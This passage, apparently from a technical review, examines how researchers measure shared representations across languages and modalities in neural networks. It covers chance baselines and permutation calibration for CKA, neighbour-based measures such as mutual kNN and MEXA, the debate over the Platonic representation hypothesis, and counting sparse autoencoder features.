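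The choice between these measures once led to opposite conclusions about multilingual BERT, an early model trained on about a hundred languages. Singh and colleagues (2019) used PWCCA and concluded that the model's representations of different languages diverge with depth. Conneau and colleagues (2020) and Muller and colleagues (2021) used CKA and found that the representations converge through the early and middle layers and separate slightly near the output. Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, give two reasons for the conflict. Singh and colleagues represented a sentence by the activation at a special opening token, while Muller and colleagues averaged over all tokens. The studies also used different measures, and replacing PWCCA with SVCCA or CKA was enough to make the first study agree with the others. Tests of the model's behaviour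 support the CKA findings.

### Chance scores in wide models

CKA can be high for activations that have nothing to do with each other. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, derive the reason. Take two sets of independent activations with dₓ and d_y neurons, where every neuron has variance 1 and no two neurons are related. The true covariance between any neuron in one set and any neuron in the other is zero. In a sample of n inputs, however, it is slightly off zero, and its expected square is 1/(n − 1). There are dₓd_y such pairs, so the expected sum of squares is

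dₓd_y / (n − 1).

CKA squares and adds up these errors, so positive and negative ones can't cancel.

To turn this into a score, let both sets have d neurons. The numerator of CKA is then about d²/n. The denominator contains the d variances, each about 1, plus the same kind of chance covariances between neurons within a set, so it is about d + d²/n. Dividing gives

CKA by chance ≈ d / (n + d).

With 4,096 dimensions and the 1,012 sentences of the FLORES devtest set, the baseline is 4,096 / (4,096 + 1,012), or 0.80. With 768 dimensions it is 0.43. The wider model would therefore appear to share almost twice as much even if neither model shared anything. Lowering the baseline to 0.05 for 4,096 dimensions would take about 78,000 sentences.

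The same error makes real differences look small. Suppose two languages partly share representations, and their CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited sentences. With 1,012 sentences and 4,096 independent dimensions, CKA would be about 0.85, only slightly above the 0.80 for unrelated activations.

Real activations start lower, because their neurons don't vary independently and equally. What matters is the effective number of dimensions,

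r = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances),

where the variances are those along the principal components, the perpendicular directions that successively account for the most variation. If all d variances are equal, r is d. If a few are much larger than the rest, r is small. The baseline becomes roughly r / (n + r), which is 0.05 when 50 equal components hold all the variance and 0.002 when two do. A model's nominal width therefore doesn't reveal its baseline, which researchers have to measure on the activations themselves.

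One remedy is debiased CKA. A sentence's dot product with itself is a sum of squares, so it is large and positive in both languages whatever the pairing. Dot products between different sentences can have either sign and largely cancel when the activations are unrelated. Debiasing removes the first kind. Let K and L be the two tables of dot products with their diagonals set to zero, and let **1** be a column of ones, so that **1**ᵀK**1** is the sum of all the entries in K. The corrected numerator is

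H(K, L) = [tr(KL) + (**1**ᵀK**1**)(**1**ᵀL**1**) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 **1**ᵀKL**1** / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

and debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) H(L, L)). The second and third terms do the work of centring. For unrelated activations the score is around zero, and it can be slightly negative.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show how much the correction can matter. They compared two image networks with fMRI and MEG recordings of people's brain activity as they looked at the same images. When they shuffled the recordings so that each image was paired with the response to another, ordinary CKA fell only slightly for fMRI and not at all for MEG. Debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled data. With the correct pairing, it was slightly positive for fMRI and still zero for MEG, so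 the high ordinary CKA scores for MEG were not evidence that the networks and the brain responded alike to the images.

### The best of many layers

Researchers often don't know which layers to expect sharing in, so they compute CKA for many layers and report the highest score. Comparing every layer of a 32-layer model with every layer of another gives 1,024 scores. If these were independent and normally distributed around the chance level, the highest would on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above chance, compared with about 2.1 for 32 scores. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which makes the real effect smaller, but the highest score expected by chance is still higher for deeper models because they have more layers to compare.

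Gröger and colleagues showed this with pairs of artificial models whose layers were pure noise. The highest CKA was greater with 128 layers than with two. Correcting each layer's score separately and then taking the maximum did not solve the problem, because the search still selects whichever layer scored highest by chance. In real models, the search can also favour layers whose variance is spread over many dimensions, because such layers score higher by chance.

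### Calibrating by permutation

Gröger and colleagues correct for both width and depth by shuffling the pairs. For one layer in two languages, the procedure has five steps.

1. Compute CKA with the correct translations.
2. Shuffle the French sentences, so that each English sentence gets a random French partner, and compute CKA again. Repeat this K times. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
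3. Put the correct score and the K shuffled scores in order and choose a threshold τ. For a 5% false-positive rate and 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st of the 201 scores.
4. Compute the p-value as (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the correct one) / (K + 1).
5. Rescale the correct score s to (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ.

A perfect score stays at 1, and any score typical of shuffled pairs becomes 0. In the earlier example of languages that share a little, s is 0.85 and τ is about 0.80, so the calibrated score is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. This is the same value that unlimited sentences would give.

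If the reported score is the highest across many layers, each shuffle must apply the same random pairing to all the layers and record the highest resulting score. The real maximum is then compared with these shuffled maxima. Shuffling doesn't change the activations, so it adds little computation. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers.

The three sentences at the start of this section fail the test because pairing them at random would give a perfect score a third of the time. Of the six possible pairings, two give a CKA of 1, because swapping cat and dog changes nothing, and the other four give 0.70.

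On artificial data, CKA calibrated by shuffling closely matches debiased CKA, but shuffling also works for other measures and for the best score across many layers. Gröger and colleagues used shuffling to re-examine claims that vision and language models become more alike as they grow, and the trend in CKA largely disappeared.

A shuffle only tests whether the pairs are related at all. If several sentences come from the same news article, CKA may exceed its baseline because the model groups them by topic in both languages, even if it can't tell the individual sentences apart. Shuffling only within articles would test for agreement at the level of individual sentences. The calibration also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, and Gröger and colleagues recommend such restricted shuffles when inputs come in groups.

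### A few dominant dimensions

Anisotropy is the tendency of activations to crowd into a narrow cone or a few dominant dimensions. Holmström and colleagues measure the cone by the average cosine similarity between 5,000 random pairs of activations, and the dominance by the number of principal components needed to account for 98% of the variance. The two need not go together:

| Model | Average cosine | Components for 98% of variance |
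|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |

In OPT-6.7B, almost any two activations point the same way, but their differences are spread over thousands of dimensions. This suggests that all the activations share one large offset. Centring removes that offset, so it doesn't distort CKA. Centring does not remove the dominant dimensions in Qwen3-8B.

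The reason they matter is visible in another form of the formula, also from Kornblith and colleagues. Let λᵢ be the variance along the i-th principal component in English, μⱼ the same for the j-th in French, and cᵢⱼ the correlation between the sentences' positions along the two. Then

CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ cᵢⱼ² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²).

CKA weights each correlation between two components by the product of their variances. If one component has 100 times the variance of another in both languages, agreement along it counts 10,000 times as much.

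Suppose one dimension has a variance of 100 and reflects punctuation, while 100 other dimensions have a variance of 1 each and represent meaning. Punctuation and meaning each account for half the variance. If the languages agree perfectly on punctuation but not at all on meaning, CKA is 10,000 / 10,100, or 0.99. If they agree perfectly on meaning but not at all on punctuation, it is 100 / 10,100, or 0.01. (Both figures leave out chance agreement.) In the first case, recomputing CKA without the largest components would reveal the disagreement on meaning, but shuffling would not, because the agreement on punctuation is real.

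Wide, evenly spread activations get a high CKA score by chance, while activations with a few dominant dimensions get a low one, but those few dimensions can determine almost the entire CKA score. Across the 21 models that Holmström and colleagues compared, average CKA ranged from 0.58 to 0.73. OPT-6.7B, trained almost entirely on English, scored 0.58, and Qwen3-8B, trained on 119 languages and dialects, scored only 0.63.

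### Changing the score without changing the model

If a few dimensions can decide the score, changing them can alter CKA while the model's behaviour stays the same. According to Murphy and colleagues, Davari and colleagues showed that CKA is sensitive to moving a subset of the inputs, and that deliberate changes can raise or lower it without affecting what the network does. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, describes researchers setting the CKA between several layers to values chosen in advance, with almost no effect on the network's function.

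Moving a few inputs can greatly change CKA, as an invented example shows. Two identical sets of activations, each with 100 independent dimensions of variance 1, have a CKA of 1. If 1% of the sentences in one set move by 100 units along an extra dimension that later layers ignore, the output stays the same, but the extra dimension now has a variance of 99 and CKA falls to about 0.10. If the same 1% of sentences move this way in both of two unrelated sets, CKA rises from 0 to 0.99.

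These manipulations don't prove that published CKA scores are wrong, because nobody trains a language model to mislead CKA. But a handful of unusual sentences could have the same effect by accident. A quick check is to recompute CKA without the sentences that have the largest centred activations and see whether the score changes much.

### Does CKA suit the study of transfer?

Del and Fishel object to CKA for a more basic reason. Much of the interest in cross-lingual similarity comes from zero-shot transfer, in which a model trained on a task in English performs it in French without any French examples. A final classifier trained on English has a fixed weight for each neuron, so it works in French only if the French activations have the right values on those same neurons. Rotating the French activations could ruin the classifier's answers without changing CKA. Del and Fishel argue that because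 the languages share one network, their neurons already correspond, and a measure should use this correspondence, as average neuron-wise correlation does.

They also present a case in which CKA fails. They trained three versions of XLM-R on English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian text, changing only where the model normalises its activations. They then trained each version on an English task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it in other languages. All three transferred about equally well. One version, Normformer, scored 79% in English, 72% in French and 71% in Bulgarian. In the other two versions, CKA between languages was fairly high at every layer. In Normformer it dropped to around zero from layer 6 to layer 12, the last, and did so again when they retrained the model from a different random start.

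The English and French activations in those layers were related. For more than half of the English sentences, the closest of 10,000 French sentences was the correct translation. SVCCA and PWCCA scores there were roughly 0.5 to 0.8, and average neuron-wise correlation also showed similarity.

The argument and the experiment identify different faults in CKA. Ignoring rotations can only make CKA too high, but in Normformer it was too low, so something else must explain the score. Del and Fishel suspect the weighting by variance or the normalisation in the denominator. A few dominant dimensions that vary differently in each language would produce this result, as in the punctuation example, but Del and Fishel did not trace the cause to particular neurons. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a low CKA doesn't rule out sharing, but only the argument supports the objection to CKA's invariances.

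### Stating the question and the null

Kornblith and colleagues themselves call measuring similarity an ill-defined problem, because it is unclear which aspects of a representation should count. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) proposes judging each measure by how well it tracks a chosen difference in behaviour. Orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance, did well on most of the paper's tests. But like CKA, it ignores rotations, and Gröger and colleagues found that its scores also rise with width.

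CKA is still useful when the question is about overall geometry and the baseline is explicit. For example, it can test whether, at layer 16 and on these 1,012 sentences, the similarities between sentences in English match those in French more closely than they match shuffled French ones. Whether a model "shares representations" is too vague a question for CKA. Fixing the layer in advance avoids searching across layers for a good score, and repeating the calculation without the largest components shows whether the result depends on a few dimensions.

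Del and Fishel accept that measures of this family are probably the best choice for comparing separate networks, such as a vision encoder and a language model. Shuffled captions supply the lower reference point, but photographs and captions match too loosely for 1 to be a realistic upper one. A better upper reference is the CKA between two sets of captions for the same photographs, written by different people and both processed by the language model. If that score were 0.6 after calibration, a score of 0.4 between photographs and captions would be fairly high.

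## Nearest neighbours and translation retrieval: is the local structure shared?

CKA uses the similarity between every two inputs, and a few large values can decide the score. Local measures depend only on which inputs lie closest to each other. Mutual kNN (mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap) compares each English sentence's nearest neighbours among the English sentences with its translation's nearest neighbours among the French sentences, and counts how many they have in common. MEXA and ILO instead put both languages in one space and check which sentences lie close to sentences in the other language. The three measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same activations, although people often treat them as tests of the same thing.

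### Comparing neighbour lists

Let N(i) be the k sentences whose English activations lie closest to those of sentence i, and let M(i) be the corresponding list in French. For n sentences,

mutual kNN = (1/n) Σ |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k.

If k is 3 and a sentence's nearest neighbours are sentences 4, 9 and 17 in English and sentences 4, 17 and 30 in French, that sentence contributes 2/3, because two of the three neighbours match. The calculation never compares an English vector with a French one, so the two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions or come from separate models. One can also hold photographs and the other captions.

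If the two spaces are unrelated, each English neighbour has a k/(n − 1) chance of being on the French list, so the expected score is also k/(n − 1). With k = 10, this is about 0.01 for 1,024 items and 0.00001 for a million. Unlike the chance level of CKA, it doesn't depend on the number of neurons.

Mutual kNN also depends only on the order of the distances, so squaring every distance in one space would leave the neighbour lists unchanged. But a few dominant dimensions can still determine which sentences are closest, so anisotropy can still affect the measure.

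### Retrieving translations and mixing languages

MEXA, which Kargaran and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether a model places a sentence closest to its own translation. Let cᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between English sentence i and French sentence j. Then

MEXA = (1/n) Σ [cᵢᵢ > cᵢⱼ and cᵢᵢ > cⱼᵢ for every j ≠ i],

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the rule that NeuronXA applies to patterns of active neurons, so the chance level is the same, and for 1,012 sentences it is 0.05%.

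The chance score is so low that almost any MEXA score is evidence of some relationship, but the relationship may be shallow. If only one sentence in the set mentions Ottawa, a model could retrieve its translation from the name alone. A set with several sentences about Ottawa would be a harder test.

Interlingual Local Overlap (ILO), from Wilie and colleagues (2025), measures how far tokens of different languages mix among each other's nearest neighbours. Its bridge part concerns how many tokens have neighbours in another language, and its reachability part concerns how many languages those neighbourhoods reach. A simplified version shows the idea. Pool the tokens of L languages, and let m(t) be the number of other languages that appear among the k nearest neighbours of token t. Then

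bridge = the share of tokens with m(t) ≥ 1,

reachability = the average of m(t) / (L − 1) over those tokens,

ILO = bridge × reachability.

With four languages, if 60% of tokens have a neighbour in another language and those tokens' neighbourhoods include two of the three other languages on average, the score is 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.40.

These formulas use language labels but no translation pairs, so random placement gives a high score instead of the usual low one. If the tokens of two equally large languages were scattered at random, a token's ten nearest neighbours would all be in its own language only about once in 1,024 cases, and the score would be 0.999. A high score therefore shows that the tokens aren't separated by language, but tokens with the same meaning may still be far apart.

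### Displaced languages that are alike inside

Suppose a model represents four sentences in both English and French, one each about a cat, a dog, prices and wages. The first two coordinates encode content and place the sentences at 0, 30, 180 and 210 degrees on a circle of radius 1 in either language. The third coordinate encodes the language, and is +3 for English and −3 for French.

The English cat sentence is much closer to the unrelated English sentence about prices (cosine similarity +0.80) than to its own French translation (−0.80). The translation is still the closest French sentence, because the French dog sentence has a similarity of −0.81.

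The table gives the scores for this case with k = 1, and for two cases in which the French circle is rotated but not displaced.

| French compared with English | Mutual kNN | MEXA | ILO (simplified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced by the language coordinate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rotated by 90 degrees | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotated by 180 degrees | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Mutual kNN is 1 in every row because cat and dog are always each other's nearest neighbours, as are prices and wages. In the last row, ILO is also 1 because the two languages occupy the same set of points, even though the French sentence about the cat is at the same point as the English one about prices.

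MEXA survives the displacement here only because the language coordinate has nothing to do with content. In general, write an English activation as a + xᵢ and a French one as b + yⱼ, where a and b are the language means. Their dot product is

a·b + xᵢ·b + a·yⱼ + xᵢ·yⱼ.

For a given English sentence, the first two terms are the same for every French candidate, but a·yⱼ is not. If a·yⱼ is very large for one French sentence, that sentence can be the closest candidate to most English sentences, regardless of their meaning. Subtracting each language's mean removes the problem, so a large rise in MEXA after centring indicates that the offset was hiding matches between translations.

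Mutual kNN needs a similar precaution when it uses cosine similarity. Adding the same vector to every embedding leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, but it can change which neighbours are nearest by cosine similarity, which depends on where the origin is.

MEXA and ILO need a fitted map to compare a vision model with a separately trained language model, so researchers debating whether such models converge have relied heavily on mutual kNN.

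### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and texts are the shadows, and larger models supposedly recover more of the reality behind them.

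Their theoretical argument concerns an idealised learner that distinguishes observations that occur close together in time from observations drawn at random. Under certain conditions, it learns a representation f such that

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant.

Two observations are similar to the degree that they occur together more often than chance would predict. If every event had exactly one image and one description, and no two events shared either, these co-occurrence probabilities would be the same for images and for text. A learner that had seen only images and one that had seen only text would then arrive at the same similarities.

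Real images and texts do not correspond in this way. Huh and colleagues themselves ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two models can agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information.

The empirical test used 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. It measured mutual kNN with k = 10 between language models and vision models, taking the best-matching pair of layers each time. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its caption neighbours matched the image neighbours in the vision models. Alignment was highest for the vision half of CLIP, which learns from captions, and fell after CLIP was fine-tuned to classify images. In another dataset, more detailed captions raised the scores.

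The highest score was 0.16, so an image and its caption shared 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours on average. That score is about 16 times what chance would give but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference between the models.

### A dispute about the metric

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment on 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibrating each score against shuffled captions to remove the effect of width and depth on chance scores. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual kNN stayed near 0.85.

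The Aristotelian representation hypothesis is that different models' representations increasingly share the same neighbours for each input, but not the same overall geometry. It is weaker than the Platonic representation hypothesis, because identical geometry implies identical neighbours but not vice versa. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the representations seem to share which items are nearby but not how far apart they are.

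Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration itself may have removed the CKA trend. It adjusts the highest score across many layer pairs, using a threshold that depends on the pair with the highest chance level. The pair with the highest real score may have a low chance level but is still judged against that threshold.

Calibration can reverse a trend. Suppose the highest CKA is 0.50 for a small model and 0.55 for a large one, and their thresholds are 0.30 and 0.40. The calibrated scores are (0.50 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.29 and (0.55 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.25, so the small model appears better aligned. The threshold rose by more than the score, perhaps because of a layer that wasn't part of the original match.

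Shi and colleagues looked for this effect in four families of language models by correlating alignment with model size. A correlation of +1 means that alignment always rises with size, and −1 means that it always falls.

| Language models | CKA trend, uncalibrated maximum | CKA trend, calibrated maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
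| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the comparison was fixed at the middle or last layer instead, the calibrated CKA trend kept its sign in all four families. This weakens the evidence against global convergence, but it isn't strong evidence for it either. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families contained only three sizes each, and three sizes fall into perfect order by chance one time in six. Using a maximum also doesn't fully explain the reversal, because calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum still reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, to −0.88.

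The trends also depend on how extreme activation values are handled. Huh and colleagues limit the most extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1. With this limit, and after subtracting the average score for shuffled pairs, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mutual kNN. Without this limit, they were −1.00 and −0.92. Mutual kNN has a predictable chance level, but its trend can still reverse if a few extreme values determine the neighbours.

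This part of the dispute is about the metric and how researchers apply it. The models and the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs were largely the same, but the choice of layers, the calibration or the treatment of extreme values changed the result.

### Newer models and better captions

Whether the trend continues in newer models depends partly on the data. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared 55 language models with DINOv2, a vision model that learns from images without captions or labels. They fitted a line to the older language models and checked whether it predicted the alignment of the newer ones, meaning those that beat Llama-3-70B on at least one benchmark. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the improvement had levelled off, and the line predicted the newer models' alignment less well than their average did. On two measures closer to ordinary language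 modelling, the trend partly continued.

Poor captions could explain some of this levelling off, since a better language model cannot recover visual details the caption leaves out. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models against DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2. They correlated each model's mutual kNN score with its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.66 on DOCCI, which pairs photographs with long, careful descriptions written by people. It was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.26 on CC3M, whose captions are short and machine-written.

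The difference seems to depend on whether a caption describes what is visible. A Wikipedia caption may give a building's name and the year of the photograph without describing what the building looks like. Length alone does not account for the difference. When the researchers used a language model to shorten the DOCCI descriptions to about a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59.

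These results are compatible with those of Koepke and colleagues, who asked a different question about the trend. Alignment can be higher in better models overall and still level off among the best ones. The trend also depends on the benchmark used to measure ability. On DOCCI, Herbst and colleagues found that alignment had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on a science test but no significant correlation with accuracy on mathematics problems. Alignment with a vision model may reflect knowledge about the visible world more than general ability.

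Scale also matters less than the original trend suggested. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, report that a text encoder with 109 million parameters aligned with vision models better than language models 660 times its size did. They attribute this to the training objective and call next-word prediction an inefficient way to achieve alignment. If they are right, the rise in alignment with scale that Huh and colleagues observed partly reflects how people currently train language models.

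### What a score of 0.3 means

The overlap between a vision model and a language model is better judged against the overlap between two models of the same modality than against the theoretical maximum of 1, because even two vision models don't produce identical neighbour lists. Herbst and colleagues measured both kinds of overlap with k = 10 and 1,024 items. On DOCCI and MSCOCO, the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, more than half the score of about 0.5 for two models of the same modality.

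More surprisingly, some of these separately trained pairs scored higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained specifically to match images with captions. This is probably because mutual kNN measures only whether an image has the same neighbours among images as its caption has among captions, and CLIP's training does not directly reward that. CLIP's training, like MEXA, compares an image's own caption with other captions. A system can therefore be good at retrieval across modalities and still have only moderate neighbour agreement.

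### How fine must the agreement be?

With only 1,024 items, an image's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the collection. A photograph of a red sports car might have any other vehicle as a neighbour because there is nothing closer. A vision model and a language model can then agree on the neighbours while sharing only broad categories.

Koepke and colleagues measured how alignment changes as more candidates are added. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, mutual kNN with k = 10 fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. With more candidates, the vision model found cars in the same pose, while the language model found captions about the same model of car. In a collection of a million items, stronger language models also no longer tended to align better with vision.

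A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million items, so some relationship remains. But Koepke and colleagues argue that the comparison with chance is irrelevant, because two models with the same representation would agree at every level of detail. High agreement is also possible in large collections, where pairs of models of the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

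When k was kept at 1% of the collection, the scores were stable and the trend with model strength returned. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in MSCOCO. With k = 10, each doubling of the number of images cut the score by about a third for a vision model paired with a language model, by 14% for two vision models, and by less than 1% for two language models that differed only in their random starting weights. They attribute the fall between vision and language at least partly to a change of scale, because the tenth neighbour is closer to the original image in a larger collection.

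The two groups accept each other's basic measurements but disagree about what convergence means. The evidence supports convergence if it means agreement on broad categories, but counts against it if it means agreement on which of a million photographs is most like a given one. Reports of a mutual kNN score should therefore give both k, the number of neighbours compared, and n, the number of items searched.

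Richer captions do not remove the gap. Koepke and colleagues described images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, in up to 500 words. They ranked all the distances between images and all those between captions, and correlated the two rankings. The agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words and reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. The figure was higher by CKA, at 83–92%, because CKA gives more weight to the few directions that distinguish broad categories.

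In the same paper, comparing only images within a category raised agreement to 77–85% of the level between two vision models. Much of the disagreement may therefore lie in how the models arrange different categories relative to each other, and not only in small differences between similar objects.

Another way to make the definition stricter is to require similar distances as well as the same neighbours. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, gave each neighbour that an image and its caption had in common a weight of

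exp(−|log D − log D′| / τ),

where D and D′ are the distances in the two models, each scaled to its own model's typical range. A smaller τ is stricter. If two distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and almost zero when τ is 0.01.

Across the 204 model pairs, the average calibrated score kept 86% of its original value at τ = 1, 39% at τ = 0.1, and 6% at τ = 0.01. Some fall was inevitable because no weight can exceed 1, but the trend with model size also flattened as the requirement became stricter. Agreement on which items were neighbours grew more with model size than agreement on how far apart they were.

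You et al. also challenged the claim that only local structure converges. For each model, they linked all n items in a minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects every item with the smallest total length. They then counted the links that the two models' trees shared. After calibration, this overlap also increased with model size, which they took as evidence of global agreement.

However, the spanning tree is less global than it sounds, because it always contains the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, provided no two distances are equal. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language trees. The remaining links agreed more than chance would predict, but showed no clear trend with size. The spanning-tree result therefore mostly repeats the mutual kNN result with k = 1.

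### Directions and use

Two languages or modalities can have perfect neighbour agreement without using the same directions. In the earlier example with the French circle rotated by 180 degrees, mutual kNN is 1, but a probe that separates animals from economics in English would misclassify every French sentence. A high MEXA score is better evidence of shared directions, because MEXA compares the vectors in common coordinates. But it doesn't show that any particular direction works in both languages, because a translation only has to be closer to the original sentence than the other candidates are.

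Between separate models, the question is whether a single rotation can line up the directions and whether the rotated directions then affect the output as expected. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested this with language models and image classifiers that had never seen text. For each word or image class, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce it:

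v = Jᵀu,

where u contains the output weights for the word or class, and J describes how a small change at that layer affects the final layer on average. They fitted a rotation between the two models on just under 600 class names and tested it on 120 others.

Adding a language model's rotated direction for a class to an image classifier's activations raised the odds of that class about 20-fold relative to the others. On a logarithmic scale, this was 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. The corresponding figure for transfer from the classifier to the language model was 20%. A rotation fitted on mismatched names had almost no effect. The transfer is real, but it is imprecise because about two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes.

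The result was different for DINOv2 and DINOv3, the vision models used in much of the convergence debate. Their activations align with those of language models, but they don't learn to output words or classes, so Murphy and Brostow added a simple classifier to each. They then compared the neighbours of each class's direction with the neighbours of the corresponding word's direction in the language models. Mutual kNN was 0.140, lower than the 0.174 they obtained when they replaced the vision models' layers with random ones. The vision and language models group photographs and captions in somewhat similar ways, but this test found no sign that changes in their activations affect the answer in similar ways.

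## Dictionary features that fire on translations of the same sentence

CKA and the neighbour measures compare whole activations, so a high score doesn't show which concepts two languages share. Neuron overlap may not show this either, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. If features respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons do, researchers can measure sharing by counting how many of the features that fire on an English sentence also fire on its translation.

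### From an activation to a list of features

Let h be an activation with d numbers, and let the dictionary have M features, usually many times more than d. An encoder computes a strength for every feature, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

f = ReLU(Eh + b),

ĥ = Df + c.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of the matrix D is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is the feature's strength on this input. In the original design, training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

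‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that drives most strengths to zero. More recent designs enforce sparsity directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest strengths, and a JumpReLU SAE sets a strength to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold for that feature.

The earlier example of superposition shows why features might be cleaner than neurons. In that example, two neurons represent three concepts as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If these directions are the rows of E and the columns of D, and b and c are zero, the activation (1, 0) gives dot products of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU removes the negative values, so only one feature fires, and the decoder returns (1, 0) exactly. The method works less well when concepts occur together. The first two concepts add up to (0.5, 0.87), which activates both of their features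 at strength 0.5 instead of 1, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, give superposition as a reason to study features instead of neurons. But SAEs are trained for accurate and sparse reconstruction, not for meaningful features, so a feature may not stand for a single concept. The reconstruction is also imperfect, and *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) treats its relative accuracy, 1 − ‖ĥ − h‖/‖h‖, as a limit on what any analysis of features can establish. Counting features will miss anything two languages share in the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

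### Counting common features

Let A be the set of features that fire on an English sentence and B the set that fires on its French translation. Researchers usually measure the overlap with the Jaccard index, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. A TopK SAE activates K features on each token, so researchers can also use the shared fraction, |A ∩ B| / K.

Some studies count only selected features. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) compares the top 20 features for classifiers trained in different languages. These top features can overlap heavily even if the full sets of active features have little in common.

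Counting treats a feature as either on or off. An alternative is to correlate how strongly each feature fires on sentences in one language with how strongly it fires on their translations, as average neuron-wise correlation does for neurons. A feature that fires equally strongly on every sentence adds to the Jaccard index but contributes nothing to this measure. For rare features, the correlation may depend on two or three sentences.

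If each language has its own model and dictionary, researchers must first decide which features correspond. *Linguistic Universals* (Zhou and Salhan, 2025) proposes computing the correlation between every pair of features from the two dictionaries, then choosing the one-to-one matching with the highest total. This search finds some agreement by chance. For 8,192 unrelated, normally distributed features and 1,012 sentences, the best match for a given feature would have a correlation of about 0.12. Shuffling the sentences in one language before the matching measures this effect. The paper also proposes shuffling the order of the features, but doing this before the matching can't change the score, because the matching will find the same pairs again.

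### Features that belong to one language

Other scores look for features that languages don't share. Deng and colleagues' monolinguality score for a feature and a language L is

ν = μ − γ,

where μ is the feature's average strength on text in L, and γ is the average of its mean strengths in the other languages. Because ν is a difference, it depends on how strongly a feature fires overall. A feature that averages 100 in French and 80 elsewhere (ν = 20) ranks as more French than one that averages 10 in French and never fires elsewhere (ν = 10).

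Deng and colleagues calculated the score from 100 sentences in each of ten languages. In most languages, one feature scored far above the rest. But in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the feature that ranked second for French was also among the top two for Spanish, so a high rank doesn't make a feature exclusive to one language. The features also respond to context as well as individual words, since the Spanish features fired more strongly on French and Korean nouns when they came at the end of a Spanish sentence.

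Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, adapted LAPE, the entropy score for neurons, to features. They called a feature specific to a language if it fired on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the example texts in that language, and less than half as often in every other language. In Llama 3.2 1B, 540 of about two million features met these conditions for one of 15 languages. The other features aren't necessarily all shared across languages, since a rare feature fails the frequency requirement even if it fires in only one language.

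### The chance level and the measured baseline

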